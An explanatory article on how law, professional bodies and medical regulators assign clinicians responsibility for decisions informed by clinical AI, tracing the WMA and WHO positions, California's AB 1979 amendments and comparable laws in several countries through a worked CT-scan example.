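# Clinicians' responsibility for decisions made with AI: the rule that AI may inform but not replace clinical judgment

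## The rule and what it means to be responsible

Clinicians (doctors, nurses and other licensed health professionals) increasingly use AI to read scans, estimate risks and draft text about their patients. Many legal systems and professional bodies apply the same rule: the clinician stays responsible for the patient's care, and AI may inform but not replace the clinician's judgment. In *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of countries in the European Region of the World Health Organization (WHO) use AI for diagnosis, but only one in 12 has a strategy to govern it.

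Suppose an AI system marks one region of a patient's head CT scan as a possible brain bleed, but the radiologist on duty, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, sees no bleed. If the radiologist is wrong, the patient may go home with a bleed that is still growing. If the software is wrong, acting on its flag leads to a needless repeat scan, perhaps a transfer to another hospital, and takes up specialists' time that other patients needed. Under the rule, the radiologist makes the decision and is responsible for it. What that responsibility includes depends on what "responsible" means, and people use the word in several senses.

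### What the software does

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or a language model to produce an output about a patient's diagnosis, risk or treatment. The system in the night case analyses images. Its makers train it on a large set of scans, and it marks regions that resemble the bleeds in that set. Clinicians could use other kinds of clinical AI for the same patient before morning. A risk score turns entries in the patient's record (age, blood pressure, test results) into a number, such as the chance that the patient will deteriorate within a day. A language model, which generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of text, can summarise the patient's file or propose diagnoses that fit the symptoms. A note-writing tool drafts the entry for the record from the audio of the consultation.

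These tools differ in how much a clinician can check. A radiologist can compare the flag with the image on the screen, but a clinician given a risk score can only ask whether the number fits the patient. Text from a language model reads just as smoothly when it is false. Language models are also used for tasks that nobody trained them for, whereas an image reader usually does one or two narrow tasks, so it is harder to specify in advance what someone reviewing the text should look for. The doctor who saw the patient can check a draft note against their memory of what the patient said, but a colleague who opens the record the next week has no memory of the visit to check it against.

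For the rule, the type of tool matters less than whether the AI is decision support or autonomous. Decision support is clinical AI whose output a clinician considers before deciding. Autonomous clinical AI is clinical AI whose output takes effect without a clinician approving it in the individual case. Often the same software can be either, depending on how the hospital connects it. The system is decision support if the flag only appears on the radiologist's screen, and autonomous if the flag pages a surgical team directly or if the system sends out "no bleed" reports on the scans it finds clean.

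Some cases fall awkwardly in between. A hospital might let the flag move a scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis, but no clinician approved the new order, so the reordering is, strictly, autonomous. Patients whose scans moved down wait longer because of it.

### Two claims in one rule

The rule combines two claims. The authority claim is that no AI output takes effect until a clinician decides. The accountability claim is that using AI does not lessen the clinician's duty to the patient. People tend to assert the two together, but either can hold without the other.

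A legislature could grant immunity from lawsuits and professional discipline to any radiologist who follows the output of a certified system. Nothing would happen to the patient until the radiologist signed the report, so the authority claim would hold in full. But her duty would shrink on every scan where she agreed with the system. In the night case, she would even have a selfish reason to report a bleed she does not see.

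Suppose instead that the hospital lets the system send out clean reports by itself overnight and lists the duty radiologist as the responsible doctor for all of them. She owes each of those patients the same as before, even though she has made none of the decisions about their reports.

"Final responsibility" usually means having authority over a clinical decision and having to answer for it. The best argument for keeping the two together is probably that both ways of separating them look bad. Someone who decides without having to answer for the decision has less reason to examine it carefully, and someone who must answer for a decision another person made cannot prevent the harm.

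The claims need different defences. The authority claim rests largely on a prediction that clinical judgment, a clinician's own assessment of what the evidence means for this patient and what should be done, will catch enough of the software's errors to be worth the time it takes. Evidence could undermine that prediction, and the obvious worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The accountability claim is mostly a choice about who should bear a burden. Finding that clinicians are bad at catching errors would not refute it, but would make the burden look much less fair.

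### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the radiologist overrides the AI's flag and reports no bleed. The patient goes home, but the bleed was real. The question "Who is responsible?" has at least four answers, because different people ask it for different purposes.

| Sense | Who asks | The question about the missed bleed | Can several parties share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide | The hospital | Who had the power to sign the report? | Seldom, since one person signs |
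| Answerability to a regulator | The body that licenses the radiologist | Did she practise as a competent radiologist should? | Each professional answers separately |
| Liability | A court, or an insurer hoping to avoid one | Who must compensate the patient? | Yes: radiologist, hospital and developer |
| Moral blame | The family, colleagues, the radiologist herself | Did she do wrong, given what she knew? | Yes, though not in fixed shares |

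Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, so it requires that harm occurred. A clinician's liability also usually depends on the standard of care, which is the skill and care that the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the same circumstances. A regulator can act even when nobody was harmed. If the radiologist had dismissed the flag without opening the images, and by luck there had been no bleed, the patient would have nothing to claim for. But the radiologist would still have done wrong, and a regulator that learned of it could reasonably ask whether she is fit to practise. If she had instead studied the images carefully and missed a bleed too faint for almost any human reader to see, few people would blame her, but somebody might still have to pay compensation.

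Responsibility also begins before the night of the report. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (2026), a review of the ethics literature, divides responsibility among clinicians, organisations and regulators, and distinguishes responsibility held before a system goes into use from responsibility that follows a decision and its outcome. In the CT case, someone at the developer (the company that makes or sells the system) chose how strong the signal must be for the software to raise a flag, and someone at the deployer (the organisation that uses it, here the hospital) accepted that setting. If the setting produces a false alarm most nights, those people have helped teach the radiologist to dismiss alarms. They have no authority over tonight's report, but they arguably share some responsibility for it.

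### What the World Medical Association adopted

Doctors' own international federation has put the rule in strong terms. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), which the federation's General Assembly adopted in Porto in October 2025, contains these provisions:

- Under a principle with the name "physician-in-the-loop", a licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review all AI outputs and retain final authority over them before they shape clinical care.
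- Final responsibility and accountability for diagnosis, indication (the reason for giving a treatment) and therapy "must always lie with the physician".
- In specific, well-defined tasks, AI may perform independently, "but always under human accountability".
- Developers, physicians and healthcare organisations should share accountability in proportion to their roles in design, deployment and use, so that liability does not default to one of them alone.

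Given the distinctions above, final responsibility and shared liability can coexist. The radiologist alone signs the report and answers to her regulator for how she read the scan, while a court divides the damages among her, the hospital and the developer. The association's drafting obscures this by using "accountability" both for what must always lie with the physician and for what several parties should share, without distinguishing the two senses.

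The conflict between the physician-in-the-loop principle and independent AI tasks is more serious. If a physician must review *all* outputs before they shape care, no AI can perform a clinical task independently, because that would mean an output shapes care before a physician has seen it. Even reordering the queue would break the principle, since it changes how long patients wait for a diagnosis.

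The sentence that allows independent tasks does not limit them to paperwork. Elsewhere the association wants a system's explainability to be proportional to the clinical risk and to "the degree of autonomy granted to the system", which suggests that some clinical systems have autonomy. There is a little support for a paperwork limit, because the association deals with administrative uses separately and asks only for "appropriate human oversight" there. But the more natural reading is that the authority claim is a default with exceptions, while the accountability claim has none. On this reading, a physician, or perhaps some other human, approves a type of task in advance and answers for the results. This position is coherent but weaker than the definition of physician-in-the-loop, and the association does not specify which tasks qualify or who the accountable human is.

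*World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration*, the World Medical Association's press release announcing the statement, omits the exception. It leaves the licensed physician with ultimate authority over every AI output that influences diagnosis, treatment or care.

The strict version creates two practical difficulties. First, it reserves review to physicians, so a nurse who receives a risk score would need a doctor to look at it before acting, even where the nurse's licence already covers the action, such as checking on a patient more often. The association asks physicians to consult the other professionals on a team but leaves ultimate clinical responsibility with the physician. Second, some hospitals have no radiologist at night, or at all, so the alternative to an unreviewed AI reading may be no reading until morning. The association itself wants AI solutions for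 low-resource settings, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that an AI flag can have no effect until a doctor reviews it. This looks like the best case for the exception, and an open argument for it would have been useful.

The World Medical Association's position had changed considerably since its *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019), which the Porto assembly rescinded. The 2019 statement already said that AI augments physicians' care and does not replace it. This was partly true by definition, because a footnote limited "health care AI" to systems that augment clinicians' work and so excluded autonomous systems. The statement had no physician-in-the-loop principle and no clause on final responsibility.

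The 2019 position on liability was much more favorable to doctors. The association reasoned that developers typically know the most about a system's risks and are best placed to reduce them. It concluded that developers, together with those who mandate the use of a system, must be accountable and liable when a malfunction or an inaccurate output causes harm. It added physicians to that list in 2025. So over six years the profession claimed more explicit authority over AI and accepted, at least on paper, a share of the liability. The new position is more consistent, but the old argument about who is best placed to reduce the risk still applies, because a radiologist can do little about how a developer trained the software.

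Neither text deals well with the night case. The 2019 clause covers inaccurate outputs, but if the bleed was real, the output was accurate and the radiologist departed from it. The 2025 statement supports her power to override the AI and calls for mechanisms that track AI recommendations against final clinical decisions, so there would be a record of the disagreement. The only guidance on how much of the liability she should then bear is the word "proportional".

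### What WHO means by human control

WHO addressed the subject as an adviser to governments. In September 2019, its Director-General appointed a group of specialists in ethics, law, human rights and digital technology, along with people from health ministries. According to WHO, the group deliberated for eighteen months over its main guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, which appeared in 2021. The guidance set out six principles, covering autonomy, well-being and safety, transparency, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability.

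Under WHO's autonomy principle, humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. This is looser than physician-in-the-loop because "humans" includes nurses, hospital committees and health ministries. WHO's principle on responsibility calls for points of human supervision upstream and downstream of the algorithm, but these need not involve a doctor approving each output. Human oversight in this broad sense means any arrangement that lets a person understand, check, reject or stop what an AI system produces. A hospital that lets software send out CT reports that show no abnormalities, audits a sample every week and can switch the system off can fairly argue that humans control the system. It is much more doubtful that any human controls the medical decision about each of those patients, which the autonomy principle also covers.

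WHO first issued guidance on large multi-modal models in January 2024. These models accept several kinds of input, such as text, images and sensor data, and WHO counts the language models behind chatbots among them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* (2026) dates the guidance to 2025, and *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* (2026) describes it as updated. WHO kept its six earlier principles and mostly added an explanation of why these models are harder to keep under control. Their answers can change over time, and people use them in ways that neither the developer nor the company selling the application anticipated.

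WHO also raised a problem that bears directly on the authority claim. Clinicians who hand routine work to computers may lose the skill to do it, and then they can no longer overrule an algorithm with confidence. If the radiologist has let the software find the bleeds for ten years, the fact that she sees none tonight is worth less. The rule would still be formally intact, and she would still sign. (The World Medical Association shares the worry, and its 2025 remedies include refresher training with simulations and periodic skills maintenance.)

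WHO gave governments several options for compensation. They could introduce a presumption of causality, under which a court assumes that the AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise. They could impose strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, although WHO conceded that this might discourage the use of more sophisticated models. Or they could set up no-fault funds that compensate patients without anyone being liable. Any of these could accompany a rule that only a clinician may decide, since a government can settle who pays compensation separately from who makes the decision.

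### Who is bound

None of these texts binds the radiologist. The World Medical Association is a federation of national medical associations, not states, and its "must" expresses an ethical obligation. A national association can copy the words into its own code, and a regulator or court may treat them as evidence of what the profession expects, but then the national body gives them force. WHO can make binding rules, such as the International Health Regulations, but it issued its AI guidance as advice to member states. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, republished the same six principles, and ITU (2022) includes a note that the document is informative and that mandatory provisions are outside its scope.

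Many countries have arrived at roughly the same rule without a treaty. Treaties are mainly useful where one state will not act unless others do, as with arms or emissions. When a country reserves clinical decisions to clinicians, its own patients get whatever safety this brings, regardless of what its neighbours do. It also already has licences, regulators and courts, and needs only to extend them to AI, as several legislatures have now done by statute.

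*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (2026), an article on doctors' duty to inform their patients, presents WHO's 2021 guidance as holding that humans "should always retain final control over medical decisions". This is slightly firmer than WHO's own short summary of the principle, which has neither "always" nor "final". A norm can become slightly stricter as it spreads by paraphrase, without anyone negotiating the change.

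Shared interests also help explain the broad agreement on the rule, which makes that agreement weaker evidence for the rule than it first appears. Physicians from 27 nations founded the World Medical Association in 1947 to protect their professional independence, according to its new president's inaugural address (World Medical Association, 2026). It now has 117 member associations and more than 10 million physicians. The president promised to respect differences in national law but ruled out any retreat from professional autonomy. An organisation with that purpose would want doctors to keep authority over AI whether or not this made patients safer. Developers also have a reason to favour the rule, because it places a clinician between their product and the patient.

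The countries agree on fairly little. Their shared wording does not specify whether the human in control must be a doctor, whether each case needs its own approval, or how to divide the cost of a mistake. In November 2026 WHO published a policy brief on liability in its European Region, and the abstract in Latest Health News' *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026) warns that uncertainty over responsibility between manufacturers, professionals and organisations may create gaps in accountability. Patients may find it difficult to establish who was at fault and what caused the harm. The radiologist's duty to the patient, and the risk she takes by dismissing the flag, depend on where she is licensed.

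## Laws that reserve clinical decisions to licensed people

Medical licensing laws forbid the public to perform certain acts, usually diagnosing, treating and prescribing. A licence exempts people who have trained, passed examinations and registered with a public body. Only a human being can go through that process, so software cannot lawfully make clinical decisions. Legislatures wrote these laws to stop untrained healers, and the ban also covers software, even though the laws do not mention AI.

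### The natural-person rule

California's Medical Practice Act allows only a natural person with a licence in good standing to practise medicine. The Medical Board of California, which licenses and disciplines most of the state's doctors, traced this rule to section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code in its *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a bill on clinical AI. AI may therefore not diagnose or treat a patient, or represent itself as a physician.

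The Act allows doctors to use AI as a tool, and they do not have to see the patient in person or in real time if the standard of care allows remote treatment. It does not require them to tell the patient about the software, although a separate 2024 law generally requires a disclaimer on clinical messages written by generative AI. The radiologist in the night case could run the bleed detector on every scan and read the images from home without telling her patients about the software. Her licence would be at risk mainly if her reading fell below the standard of care.

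The natural-person rule is weak when the unlicensed party is a program, partly because it binds only persons. If a hospital lets software send out "no bleed" reports overnight, nobody can prosecute the software or suspend its licence. A regulator would have to argue that the hospital, the developer or the doctor named on the reports had practised medicine through the software. That argument seems sound, but the regulator would have to make it case by case.

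The rule's other weakness is that it specifies who may decide but not how. A licensed radiologist can sign whatever the software proposes without breaking the rule, because no unlicensed person has made the decision. She may later face discipline or a negligence claim. A legislature that wants to prevent this kind of signing has to regulate how clinicians use the software's output when they decide, and such a rule is hard to word.

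California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from posing as licensed professionals. According to Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*, the ban covers titles, letters after a name and phrases that imply clinical authority. But a system can make a clinical decision without posing as a doctor, a problem the state took up in AB 1979.

### From a ban to "reasonable steps"

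California Assembly member Mia Bonta introduced AB 1979 in February 2026, and the California Nurses Association, a union of registered nurses, sponsored it. The official digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that the bill began as a placeholder, with one technical change to a medical privacy law. Amendments in March turned it into a ban on hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices using AI for "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment" by a licensed professional. The ban would leave little for AI to do beyond routine messages. According to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026), the banned uses included assessing patients, educating them and their families, handing a patient over to a colleague, and any other documentation that takes professional expertise.

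On April 9 the Assembly narrowed the ban to AI that would "replace the use of professional judgment". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026), a coalition of physicians, hospitals and health plans still objected that the phrase was so vague it would effectively ban AI in health care. The California Medical Association objected that the bill would prohibit early warnings of deterioration and summaries of complex records, even under a physician's direct supervision. That objection fits the March wording much better than the April 9 wording, since a tool that a physician supervises does not obviously replace the physician's judgment. The committee nevertheless proposed dropping the word "replace".

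The April 23 draft replaced it with two duties. A hospital would have to prevent any clinical decision "based solely on the output" of decision support software, and ensure that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when reviewing and approving a decision based on such output. The hospitals still objected, and in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026), writing for the California Hospital Association, urged Assembly members to vote no, arguing that AI tools save lives when clinicians stay at the forefront. The Assembly passed the bill two days later by 48 votes to 15.

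The Senate then weakened the duties in two steps. In June, it changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise". On July 2, it deleted the "solely" sentence and put "take reasonable steps to" in front of the remaining duty, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows. A hospital that must *ensure* a result breaches its duty if the result does not come about, but one that must take reasonable steps can comply by making a reasonable effort, even if a radiologist never looks at the images.

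Earlier drafts had forbidden AI to direct unlicensed staff in licensed work. Alongside its deletions, the July amendment added a sentence that also forbade AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves to a licensed person. This expressly applied the natural-person rule to the deployer and closed most of the first gap.

### Who wanted the bill

AB 1979 had support from unions and consumer groups, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, the National Union of Healthcare Workers and Consumer Watchdog. The Board of Behavioral Sciences, which regulates therapists, also supported the bill, although its staff had worried that earlier drafts did not define "professional judgement". The Medical Board of California stayed neutral. Its staff's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April 23 draft called the goal "laudable" but left open whether the bill struck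 the right balance.

The opponents included hospital groups, the health system Kaiser Permanente, the medical records company Epic, the technology lobby TechNet and a long list of chambers of commerce. Many of these groups opposed the bill only "unless amended", and some dropped their opposition once it was amended. California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) gives the association's final position as neutral, and the California Medical Association is missing from the lists of opponents that the two boards compiled in the summer.

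More surprisingly, the California Radiological Society was on those lists of opponents, even though the bill was meant to protect radiologists' judgment from software. Nurses supported the bill. The two groups probably disagreed because the bill placed its duties on whoever deploys the AI. Many doctors own or run practices, so the duties would fall on them, and they already have authority over the decision. Most nurses work with software that an employer chose. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the California Nurses Association's president, Sandy Reding, complained that corporations "want machines to overrule us". Requiring employers to leave room for employees' judgment would help those nurses, but for a doctor with a private practice it is mostly another rule to follow.

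Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on September 30, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reported that on the same day he vetoed SB 903, on AI in psychotherapy, and AB 2575, on overrides and liability. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) explains that most California bills take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, which for AB 1979 would be January 1, 2027.

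### What California enacted

The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, adds section 22758.5 to the Business and Professions Code. The section requires health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to perform a licensed clinical function independently, or to "direct, guide, supervise, or instruct" unlicensed staff in performing one. Trainees working towards a licence on a supervised course may use such tools.

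"Provider" here means anyone with a licence or certificate under the state's healing-arts laws, acting within their scope of practice. A nurse who gets a risk score has the same protection for her nursing decisions as the radiologist has for the scan. Under the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop principle, the score would go to a doctor first. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) makes the measure's coverage less clear by putting it under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call", though the line beneath mentions other licensed providers too.

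The definition of a clinical decision support system also narrowed as the bill was amended. It now covers AI that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to aid decisions on the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. It excludes bookings, reminders, payments and patient education when those tasks don't require a licence. In April, the bill still counted educating a patient as a clinical decision. The status of a system that explains wound care to someone going home from hospital now depends on whether the explanation requires a nurse's or doctor's licence.

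The penalties changed more than the duties. Under the March draft, a hospital that wilfully or repeatedly broke the rule would have committed a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to 180 days in jail, or both. The April 23 draft also classed a violation as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each. The July draft dropped the unfair-competition clause and relied on the sanctions in the hospital and clinic licensing laws. The enacted section contains no specific penalty for a hospital or clinic. A physician who violates it answers to the Medical Board or its osteopathic counterpart, and a licensing board may seek an injunction if the violation amounts to practising without a licence.

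The party with the main duty therefore faces the least definite sanction. This may matter less than it seems, because the section preserves every remedy that a licensing board or enforcement agency already has, and a public prosecutor could still try to use California's general Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice. But a hospital's lawyer comparing the drafts would notice that the legislature removed the express penalties.

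### The wordings applied to the night case

There are at least three ways to use the bleed detector. In the first, the flag appears on the radiologist's screen and she reads the scan herself. In the second, she signs the software's proposed report without opening the images. In the third, the software sends out "no bleed" reports with no clinician involved.

| Wording | Flag on her screen | She signs without looking | Software reports alone |
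|---|---|---|---|
| March: no AI for "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| April 9: no AI to "replace" professional judgment | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| April 23: no decision "based solely" on the output | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Enacted: reasonable steps so that she "retains the ability" to judge | Allowed | No breach by the hospital if she could have looked | Forbidden, under the separate ban on independent performance |

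The March wording would have forbidden the flag even as a second check on a scan the radiologist had already read, because a second reading of a CT also takes professional judgment. That ban would have had no obvious benefit to patients. The other wordings all permit decision support and forbid the unsupervised reports, but they differ on whether a radiologist may sign a report without checking it.

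Deciding whether software "replaces" clinical judgment requires comparing the work with how it would have gone without the software. This is simple if a program takes over the whole reading. It is harder if the radiologist used to spend four minutes on each scan and now spends one, because the software has already searched for bleeds. The software has then replaced only some of her judgment, and the draft did not specify how much a hospital may replace. The comparison also becomes harder every year, because once most hospitals use the detector, few people will remember what a reading without it involved.

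"Solely" is about the reasons for a single decision, and it can forbid too much or too little. Suppose the radiologist examines the images closely, sees no bleed, and orders a repeat scan anyway because the software is often right about faint bleeds. The flag is her only evidence of a bleed. On a strict reading, she has based the decision solely on the output, and the draft would have forbidden what may well be the sensible course. A looser reading would save her, because she also considered the patient's headache and the danger of sending a bleed home. But the same reading would excuse a colleague who never opened the images and knew only that the patient had a headache. (EU data protection law has a similar difficulty with "solely automated" decisions.)

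That colleague would have violated the companion duty in the April 23 draft, because he exercised no independent judgment. After the June amendment, he needed only the ability to judge. This suggests that the word "exercises" mattered more than "solely", and that the June amendment weakened the requirements more than the July deletion did.

Still, there is a decent argument for the enacted wording, "retains the ability", because it ties the hospital's duty to things the hospital can change. A hospital cannot observe whether a radiologist is thinking, so it could not check whether it was meeting a duty to ensure that she does. It does control whether the images open beside the AI's flag, whether she can reject the flag, and whether she must explain herself when she does. An inspector can check all of these without guessing at anyone's reasons.

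The weakness of the enacted duty is that every radiologist in a hospital could be free to disagree with the software and never do so. Bonta's case for the bill cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they were helped by a systematically biased model, and she concluded that a human in the loop was no panacea. Nothing in her account suggests that those clinicians were unable to disagree with the model. If the study is a guide, the freedom to disagree that the duty protects is not enough to prevent the kind of errors Bonta cited in support of the bill.

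Much will depend on what counts as ability, which the section does not define. A hospital that ordered its radiologists to accept every flag would plainly be in breach. One that disciplined them for overrides would arguably be in breach too, even without the express protection in AB 2575. Workload is a harder case. If the night list allows forty seconds for each scan, the radiologist has the authority to disagree and the images needed to do so, but no time to form a view. The wording does not require a court to treat adequate time as part of the ability to exercise judgment, but a court could, and probably should, because otherwise a hospital could meet the duty by offering an override that radiologists have no time to use. It is even less certain that ability includes skill, which WHO fears clinicians will lose as software takes over routine work.

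The bans leave unclear whether software performs a clinical function that needs a licence when its flag pages the surgical team directly. Contacting surgeons doesn't need a licence, and they will decide for themselves what to do. But the page goes out because the software has classified the scan as a probable bleed, which looks like diagnosis. Moving the scan up the radiologist's queue raises the same question, though less sharply. The definition mentions the timing of care, so the duty to preserve her judgment applies, and the hospital should at least let her see and change the order. The ban on independent performance applies only if setting the order of the queue is licensed work.

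The ban on directing unlicensed staff is clearer. A small hospital with no radiologist at night breaks the law if its software shows an unlicensed assistant a message that a scan is clean and the patient can leave, even if the message is correct. AB 1979 makes no exception for places where the scan would otherwise go unread until morning, and it has no waiver procedure like the one Utah uses for trials of autonomous systems.

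In a press release after the final vote, National Nurses United still described AB 1979 as ensuring that health care entities cannot use AI to "replace the clinical judgment" of a licensed professional, although the legislature had removed that phrase in April. The description fairly represents the ban on independent performance but overstates the duty to preserve ability. Bonta's statement in the same press release used the enacted phrase.

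### Comparable laws elsewhere

Italy has the most direct provision. Article 7 of its Law 132 of 2025, a general statute on AI, treats AI systems in healthcare as support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, and leaves the decision in every case to members of the medical profession. Because it assigns the decision itself, it doesn't use adverbs, as California does, to describe how the software may influence that decision. The unsupervised "no bleed" reports would be unlawful under this article. It is less clear how the article applies to the radiologist who signs without looking, since the decision was still formally hers, or to a nurse who acts on a risk score within her own competence, since the article refers only to the medical profession. The article gives patients a right to know that AI is in use and requires systems to be reliable and periodically checked,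 but it sets no penalty.

Japan reached a similar position without new legislation. Article 17 of its Medical Practitioners' Act forbids anyone but a doctor to practise medicine. In December 2018 the health ministry issued a notice on how that article applies to programs that support diagnosis and treatment. Under the notice, the doctor still diagnoses and treats, and is responsible for the final judgment. The notice is an official interpretation and creates no new offence, but practising medicine without a licence is already a crime in Japan. Because the notice deals with programs that support a doctor, it gives little guidance on software that reports by itself, though under article 17 only a doctor could lawfully make the diagnosis.

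China and India wrote their provisions for remote care, where a patient may not be able to tell who or what is answering. China's 2022 trial rules on the supervision of internet diagnosis and treatment require doctors to verify their identity before a consultation. AI software may not impersonate or replace the doctor, and nobody may use AI to generate prescriptions automatically. The word "replace" causes less trouble here than it did in California, because it refers to whether a doctor conducted the consultation, not how much judgment the doctor exercised. In late 2025, China's National Health Commission and other agencies set a goal of near-universal AI assistance in primary care by 2030. This goal is consistent with the ban on replacing doctors, but following both depends heavily on distinguishing assistance from replacement.

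India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020 require doctors to communicate with patients directly as well as make the clinical decisions. AI may help a registered doctor with evaluation, diagnosis and management, but it may not counsel patients or prescribe for them. A doctor who approved an AI-written explanation and let a chatbot send it would satisfy a rule about who decides, but would probably breach the Indian guidelines. The guidelines would apply to the CT scan only if the consultation were remote. They would then permit the AI's flag but require a doctor to tell the patient what it meant.

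Illinois took the same approach to psychotherapy and went further. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and for tasks such as preparing notes, but they need the client's written consent if the tool records or transcribes the session. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. It may not communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions, even if a professional reviews its output. The law treats the therapist's judgment as a safeguard for treatment plans, but it bars AI from therapeutic conversation because it treats human contact as part of the therapy. That reason would still apply if the software were proven to make fewer mistakes. In the same field, California's SB 903 would have let AI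 score a mental health questionnaire but not interpret the result, according to Nonalgorithmic.

Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows a practitioner to use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment, if the practitioner acts within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits the use, and the practitioner reviews all AI-created records to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. The practitioner must also tell patients about the AI. The review requirement makes the law stricter than California's in one respect, but it covers only the AI's records. A radiologist who carefully read the software's draft report but never opened the images could argue that she had complied, although the standard of care would still require her to look at them.

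| Law | Who is bound | What it reserves to people | What AI may still do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1979 (2026) | Hospitals, clinics, doctors' offices, group practices | Every clinical function that needs a licence | Inform licensed staff; handle routine messages and bookings | Board discipline for physicians; injunctions against unlicensed practice; none specific to hospitals |
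| Italy, Law 132/2025, article 7 | Healthcare in general; the article singles out no party for this duty | The decision in prevention, diagnosis and treatment | Support that decision | None in the article |
| Japan, 2018 notice on article 17 | Anyone who is not a doctor | Medical practice, including the final judgment | Support diagnosis and treatment | For unlicensed practice: up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 1 million yen, or both |
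| China, 2022 internet diagnosis rules | Institutions and doctors that provide care online | The consultation and the prescription | Assist the doctor | Sanctions under existing medical law |
| India, 2020 telemedicine guidelines | Telemedicine platforms and registered doctors | Counselling and prescribing | Assist with evaluation, diagnosis and management | Blacklisting of the platform; professional discipline |
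| Illinois, 2025 therapy law | Anyone who offers therapy | Therapeutic decisions and communication | Administrative tasks, notes, and plans that a therapist approves | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Texas, SB 1188 (2025) | Healthcare practitioners | Review of AI-created records | Recommend a diagnosis or treatment | Civil penalties from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation; licence discipline |

Whom the law binds probably affects the radiologist more than which verb it uses. Texas places the duty on her, so a hospital that gives her too many scans to review puts her in breach. California places the duty on the hospital, so she could cite the same workload as evidence that her employer had failed. Neither state's provision covers an insurer that uses AI to refuse payment for the repeat scan, which is a matter for separate laws. Under most of these laws, if the radiologist is at fault, any sanction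 would most likely come from her licensing body.

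## What medical regulators require of clinicians who use AI

A medical regulator decides who may practise, so it can stop a doctor from working, which a court hearing a negligence claim cannot do. It sets the duties that come with a licence and receives complaints from patients, colleagues and employers. Its staff close the weak complaints and investigate the rest. If a panel or tribunal finds that a clinician failed to meet these duties, it can usually warn her, put conditions on her practice, suspend her or remove her from the register. It can do this without proof that a patient suffered harm that a court would compensate.

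The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), to which the US licensing boards belong, wrote in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that a doctor who simply follows an AI recommendation, without her own rationale, may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A board that learns a radiologist signed the software's report without reading it may therefore have a reason to act, even if the patient is fine.

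Tribunals can suspend doctors for poor communication and record-keeping alone. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Tribunal suspends oncologist over CT scan omission*, a British tribunal suspended an oncologist for 12 months in November 2024 after he did not tell a patient the results of a CT scan and prescribed chemotherapy without documenting the consultation. The case did not involve AI, but a doctor who leaves results and records to software could fail in the same ways.

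The sanction also depends on the circumstances. Decision makers at the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, weigh how serious the concern is, its context and how the doctor has responded, according to Clinical Services Journal's *New GMC guidance on handling of fitness to practise concerns*. A radiologist who signed one report unread at the end of a double shift, and admitted it, would probably be treated much more leniently than one who had done it every night for a year.

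These requirements apply only to registered clinicians. As the FSMB acknowledges, medical boards regulate the doctors who use a tool, not the tool itself. In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the General Medical Council expects developers and employers to remain responsible for the systems they create, test and update, but it cannot discipline a software company.

### Advice, guidelines and one binding resolution

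Regulators have only recently addressed clinicians' use of AI. In FMRAC's *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Medicine* (2022), a working group of Canada's medical regulators thought it premature to recommend even minimum guidance and wanted more evidence from real use first. By 2026, at least two provincial regulators had published guidance.

Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine has gone furthest, adopting *Resolução CFM N° 2.454, de 11 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026), which took effect in August 2026. The Brazilian Medical Association, in *Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (2026), describes it as the country's first rule devoted entirely to AI in medicine. A doctor who breaches it faces ethical sanctions, in addition to any civil or criminal liability.

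Most of the other texts are less binding. FSMB's report is nonbinding, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA), which regulates doctors in that Canadian province, presents *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025) as advice that does not define a standard of practice. The General Medical Council and Ahpra, the agency that registers Australia's health practitioners, mostly explain how their existing codes apply to AI.

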